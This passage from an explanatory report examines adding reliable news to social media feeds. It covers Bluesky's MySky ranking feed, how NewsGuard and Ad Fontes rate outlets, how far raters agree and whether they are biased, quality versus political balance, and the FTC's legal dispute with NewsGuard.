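Meta then moved away from news. In 2021, Facebook began reducing political content in people's feeds. In 2023, the company blocked news in Canada in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. In 2024, it closed Facebook's news section in the United States, saying news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds worldwide. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would bring political content back, with more personalization. This policy is very different from Add News, because posts chosen for their political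 interest need not come from reliable outlets or from both sides.

In March 2026, members of the Challenge team announced GreenEarth, a project to create open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, so that at least one platform would use what they had learned. In August they renamed its main feed MySky, which had more than 60,000 daily users by then, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026). The research project run from UC Berkeley and Georgetown University kept the old name.

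MySky users can see and change how the feed chooses posts. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show a settings panel with adjustable sliders that draw 30% of candidate posts from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts. The feed then ranks posts by predicted engagement and by how constructive they are, weighted equally unless the user changes this.

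None of those settings adds news from rated outlets, so the project has left out the method with the largest estimated reduction in polarization and adopted one closer to Uprank Bridging, which had no significant effect by itself. AT Protocol's *MySky*, an article Stray wrote for developers in September 2026, says the Challenge showed that bridging feeds "measurably reduce affective polarization". The two bridging algorithms together reduced it by 0.029 SD, but that result is significant only at the 10% level, and one of the two also demoted toxic posts.

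There are practical reasons to choose ranking by constructiveness: it works on posts already on the network, needs no list of approved outlets and seems to reduce users' enjoyment less. Enjoyment matters because people have to choose the feed. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (October 2026), Stray writes that people have to actually want to use the algorithm, and invites other developers to copy it.

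The team also plans to let users describe the feed they want in their own words, and a language model would score posts using that description. A user could then ask for more reliable news from both sides. But like Levy's subscriptions, this would reach only people who wanted such news.

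## Who decides which news is good enough to add?

For Add News, two American companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, largely decided which news was good enough, because the designers used only outlets that both companies rated as highly reliable. Experts mostly agree on which outlets are more reliable than others, but they disagree enough to change which ones pass a given cut-off. Reliability ratings can't determine how much of the added news should come from the left or the right. In the United States, the use of such ratings has become the subject of political and legal dispute.

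### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine tests. An outlet passes or fails each one, and gets either all of its points or none:

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
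| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives information about them | 5 |

A NewsGuard journalist examines a site and asks the publisher for comment if the site seems likely to fail a test. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the rating. NewsGuard calls sites with 75 to 99 points "generally credible" and those with 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions". It considers sites below 60 unreliable.

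The total score doesn't show which tests an outlet failed. A site that failed the two most important tests and passed the other seven would get 100 − 22 − 18 = 60 points, just enough to count as credible with exceptions. A site that reported accurately and failed only the four tests about ownership, advertising, editors and writers would get 75. A platform that cares mainly about accuracy could require sites to pass the two most important tests as well as reach a minimum total.

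### How Ad Fontes scores an outlet

Ad Fontes rates individual articles and combines the results. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, describe panels of at least three analysts, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. Each analyst scores an article's reliability from 0 to 64 and its slant from −42 (left) to +42 (right). If all the scores are within eight points of each other, Ad Fontes averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article and may change their scores. If they still disagree, a second panel rates it.

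Ad Fontes scores an outlet using at least 15 rated articles, which its staff choose mainly from those the outlet displays most prominently. Articles with a reliability score below 24 count more heavily than others, so a few misleading stories can lower the score of an otherwise good outlet. Ad Fontes does not publish the formula.

Its reliability score depends on the type of content as well as its accuracy. Factual reporting gets 48 to 64 points, analysis 32 to 48 and ordinary opinion 24 to 32. A careful opinion magazine will therefore score lower than a news agency even if it makes no mistakes. Otero and colleagues note that straightforward factual reporting clusters near the middle of the slant scale. A high cut-off will therefore tend to select moderate outlets and leave fewer that could show people the other side's arguments.

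### Do different raters agree?

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying score explained 68% of the variation.

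Some of this agreement comes from easy cases, since nearly any expert will put Reuters above the conspiracy site Infowars. Add News had to choose among better outlets, where the order can depend on the rater. These are some of the ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Outlet | NewsGuard | Ad Fontes | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
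| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Ad Fontes ranked the *Chicago Tribune* above *The New York Times*, while the other two raters ranked it below. With a cut-off of 0.60, Fox News would pass on Ad Fontes' ratings but fail on NewsGuard's.

The same cutoff can also be strict on one scale and lenient on another. About 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because the fact-checkers' list of 60 sites contained mostly poor ones. Requiring a high score from two raters, as Add News did, protects against one rater's mistakes but can exclude a good outlet that only one has rated. In the data Lin and colleagues used, NewsGuard had rated 8,178 sites and Ad Fontes only 283, 264 of which NewsGuard had also rated.

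Groups of ordinary people can also judge news fairly well. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to judge the accuracy of 207 articles from their headlines and opening sentences. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

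That experiment tested articles rather than outlets. Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism research, describes crowd ratings of whole websites as generally reliable at separating good sources from bad ones, but adds that nobody has shown the ratings can withstand manipulation. If a high rating put an outlet's posts into millions of feeds, its supporters would have a strong reason to organise votes for it.

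### Quality or balance

Suppose a platform wants to add 120 posts to a user's feed from 40 outlets that passed a reliability test. Of these outlets, 20 lean left, 14 are moderate and 6 lean right. These numbers are invented, but any uneven split creates the same problem.

It could give every outlet three posts. The user would then see 60 posts from the left, 42 from moderate outlets and 18 from the right. Or it could fix the shares at 25% left, 50% moderate and 25% right, as Add News did for its pool. Each right-leaning outlet would then supply five posts and each left-leaning one only 1.5, although all passed the same test.

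The earlier rough calculation from Levy's experiment, which starts from a feed where 17% of the partisan news comes from the other side, can show what this might do to the thermometer gap:

| Rule | Posts per outlet (left, moderate, right) | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every outlet | 3, 3, 3 | −0.3 degrees | −3.2 degrees |
| Fixed shares | 1.5, 4.3, 5 | −1.5 degrees | −1.5 degrees |

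The average effect is similar, but with equal weights almost all of it comes from conservatives reading liberal outlets. Conservatives could reasonably object to that. They may also respond less than the calculation assumes, since only about 35% of them accepted a liberal outlet in Levy's experiment.

A platform could avoid unequal weights by using only the six best left-leaning outlets, the 12 best moderate ones and all six right-leaning ones, with five posts each. But this would exclude 14 left-leaning and two moderate outlets that had passed the test. The platform could also lower the standard for right-leaning outlets until more qualified, but this would add less reliable news.

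Fixed shares also make the slant rating very important. If a rater moved one of the 14 moderate outlets into the left-leaning group, that outlet's allocation would fall from 4.3 posts to 1.4, with no change in its reliability. Fixed shares seem better for reducing hostility because they show both camps some news from the other side. But using them is a political decision, and the platform should say so rather than present the result as a ranking by quality.

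### What an outlet's rating misses

Rating a whole outlet gives its best and worst articles the same score. Lin and colleagues point out that *The New York Times* scores well for quality but can publish left-leaning articles, and that low-quality sites often republish accurate stories from the Associated Press. Otero and colleagues attribute much of the left slant of *The New York Times* and the right slant of *The Wall Street Journal* to their opinion sections.

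An outlet's average slant may not match what a user sees, because an algorithm chooses individual posts. Suppose 80% of an outlet's articles have a slant of 0 and the other 20% are opinion pieces at −20. Their simple average is −4, which is close to the middle. But if the opinion pieces best match the arguments already in a user's feed, the algorithm could show the user only those.

Rating each article would help. Ad Fontes now rates about 150,000 articles a day with a machine learning model trained on its analysts' scores. The model's scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average, while the typical spread among the analysts is about three. Each of Ad Fontes' slant categories spans 12 points, so the model can identify strongly slanted articles but will put some borderline ones in the wrong category. It will also learn any bias the analysts share.

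Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Demand for Online News, Inertia, and Misperceptions*, planned a related trial on Facebook with about 3,100 people. They varied what people knew about outlets and whether they had to make a choice, rather than assigning them news of a particular slant or quality. Some participants would revise the list of news pages they followed without being given extra information. Others would first see the outlets' slant or their NewsGuard scores, and one group would see the scores without having to choose.

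The plan contains no results, but the same researchers' 2026 experiment, described earlier, is probably this trial, since it also had Facebook users revise their lists of news pages. The plan excluded very unreliable outlets from the choices offered, which would partly explain any improvement in the quality of the pages people followed. It did not list polarization as an outcome, so the trial was not designed to show whether slant or quality matters more for hostility. Researchers could test this by adding equally reliable outlets with different slants to some randomly chosen feeds, and outlets with similar slants but different reliability to others.

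### Are the raters biased?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, has said that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. In a petition to the agency, NewsGuard (2026) replied that it scores Fox News higher than MSNBC, the conservative *Washington Examiner* higher than the liberal Daily Beast, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos.

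Two of these pairs also appear in the combined ratings that Lin and colleagues published, which exclude NewsGuard's scores. Those ratings also put the Daily Caller ahead of Daily Kos (0.47 to 0.41), but they put MSNBC ahead of Fox News (0.59 to 0.53). NewsGuard rated the conservative outlet more favorably than the other raters did, at least when comparing Fox News with MSNBC, though the combined ratings are several years older.

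A few pairs can't rule out a bias across thousands of sites. A lower average score for conservative outlets wouldn't prove bias, because the outlets may differ in accuracy. A better test would have raters score the same articles with and without the outlets' names. If the gap between the scores of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets shrank when the names were hidden, the raters were probably judging the outlets' reputations as well as their reporting.

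Politically mixed panels are a partial safeguard against bias. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* acknowledges that its chart is biased ("Yes it is!") and presents balanced panels as a way to limit that bias. Its analysts see each other's scores and can change their own, so one persuasive person may influence the rest. AllSides, a company that rates bias, has a method in which six reviewers from the left, centre and right score an outlet independently. This reduces the reviewers' influence on each other, but it also makes them less likely to catch something that only one of them noticed.

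Another option is to combine many raters' judgments, as Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* does. It uses only lists from raters who commit to being nonpartisan. Pooling reduces the influence of any one rater's bias but, as Lin and colleagues note, does not reduce a bias that all the raters share.

### Who gains power, and is the balance false?

Even fair ratings give someone power over what people read. A platform that adds posts from 95 outlets gives those outlets free publicity, and a new local newspaper gets none until someone rates it. Adding news is a milder use of power than removing posts, because everything else stays in the feed. But it still pushes other posts down, and most users would never know who chose the list.

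Published criteria let outlets see why they failed and dispute the result. NewsGuard publishes their comments and complaints, and it says its rating process has improved practices at more than 2,000 sites. But outsiders can't easily check a whole list of ratings. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five example ratings, and Ad Fontes keeps its weighting formula secret.

Users could also choose the outlets themselves or which company's ratings to use. This best addresses the worry about power, but it would probably weaken the effect on hostility, since many people would remove outlets from the other side. A reasonable compromise is to start with a balanced list, show users why each post appeared, and let them mute outlets or turn the feature off.

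Critics of balanced lists also object that if one side has fewer reliable outlets, equal shares can give the impression that both sides' media are equally good. Otero and colleagues acknowledge a similar complaint about their chart, and stress that a place in the middle does not mean an outlet is best. In a feed, a minimum standard of reliability answers part of the objection, because balance then does not require adding false stories. But each outlet on the side with fewer still gets more space than an equally reliable one on the other side. That may be acceptable if the aim is to help people understand their opponents, but it is harder to defend if the only aim is to inform people.

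### The American dispute over ratings

The main legal fight concerns advertising, where agencies have used ratings to decide which sites should carry their clients' ads. In November 2024, Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. Brendan Carr, now chair of the Federal Communications Commission, called it part of a "censorship cartel". U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes what followed:

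- **May 2025:** The FTC demanded records about NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications. NewsGuard eventually handed over more than 41,000 pages.
- **September 2025:** The FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on conditions that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.
- **February 2026:** NewsGuard sued, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism.
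- **April 2026:** The FTC settled with three more advertising groups and dropped its demand for records. A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions for the time being, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed.

The FTC says its campaign defends competition. It alleges that the agencies colluded on common "brand safety" standards, which denied advertising money to sites with disfavored political views. The three companies that settled in April did not admit wrongdoing, according to UPI. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, so all six largest agencies are now under such orders. When it rejected NewsGuard's petition, the FTC also denied that its demand for records was retaliation.

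NewsGuard argued its appeal on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked its lawyer what kind of harm the FTC had caused. They do not appear to have ruled by early December. In a similar case in October 2025, the same appeals court voted 2–1 to leave in place a block on the FTC's investigation of the watchdog Media Matters, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. That panel thought the FTC had not shown it was likely to win.

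None of these orders stops a platform from adding news to its own feeds. The FTC's case depends on companies acting together, and a platform can choose outlets on its own. But the April settlements bar the agencies from steering advertisers' money on the basis of "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. Add News selected outlets on much the same basis, so a platform that copied it could expect political attacks and perhaps an investigation.

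An American law requiring platforms to add reliable news would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". NewsGuard (2026) quotes this passage in its complaint to argue against officials who think ratings hurt conservatives, but it applies just as well to officials who want platforms to show more reliable news.

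Some European countries require public-interest media to be displayed prominently, though mainly on television screens. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 requires the menus of smart TVs and similar devices to make certain public-interest programs easy to find. Britain's Media Act 2024 gives the apps of public service broadcasters, such as the BBC, a prominent place on connected televisions. In *Transmission Critical* (2025), the British regulator Ofcom recommended that these broadcasters' programs be prominent on YouTube too. This proposal is closer to Add News, but it favors particular broadcasters rather than any outlet that meets a standard.

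### Would this work in other countries?

The method depends on ratings that many countries lack. NewsGuard covers nine countries, all in Europe, North America or Oceania. Ad Fontes began regularly rating foreign outlets' domestic coverage in March 2025 and had rated more than 140 of these outlets by July 2026. It judges their slant by each country's own politics, but its analysts must live in the United States and may use translation tools. A platform should check such ratings with local journalists and readers before relying on them.

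Balance is also harder to define in a country with several parties. A voter might rate their own party at 75 degrees and three others at 60, 50 and 15, with most of their hostility directed at the last. If no outlet read by that party's supporters passes the reliability test, a feed with equal shares of left, centre and right might not reduce that hostility. Researchers would have to measure feelings toward each party separately, because an average could hide hostility toward one of them.

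Strong public broadcasters could make added news less useful, since people in every political camp may already get reliable news from the same source. They could also make it easier to choose which outlets to add, if supporters of most parties trust the broadcaster. But state ownership alone is little evidence of quality. NewsGuard may fail a government-owned outlet for repeating the government's false claims, especially if no charter protects the outlet's independence.

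Altay and colleagues ran the closest test in such countries, an experiment in France and Germany. It found no measurable change in dislike of political opponents, but it could easily have missed an effect like that of Add News. The American result is therefore a good reason to run the experiment in other countries, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome there.
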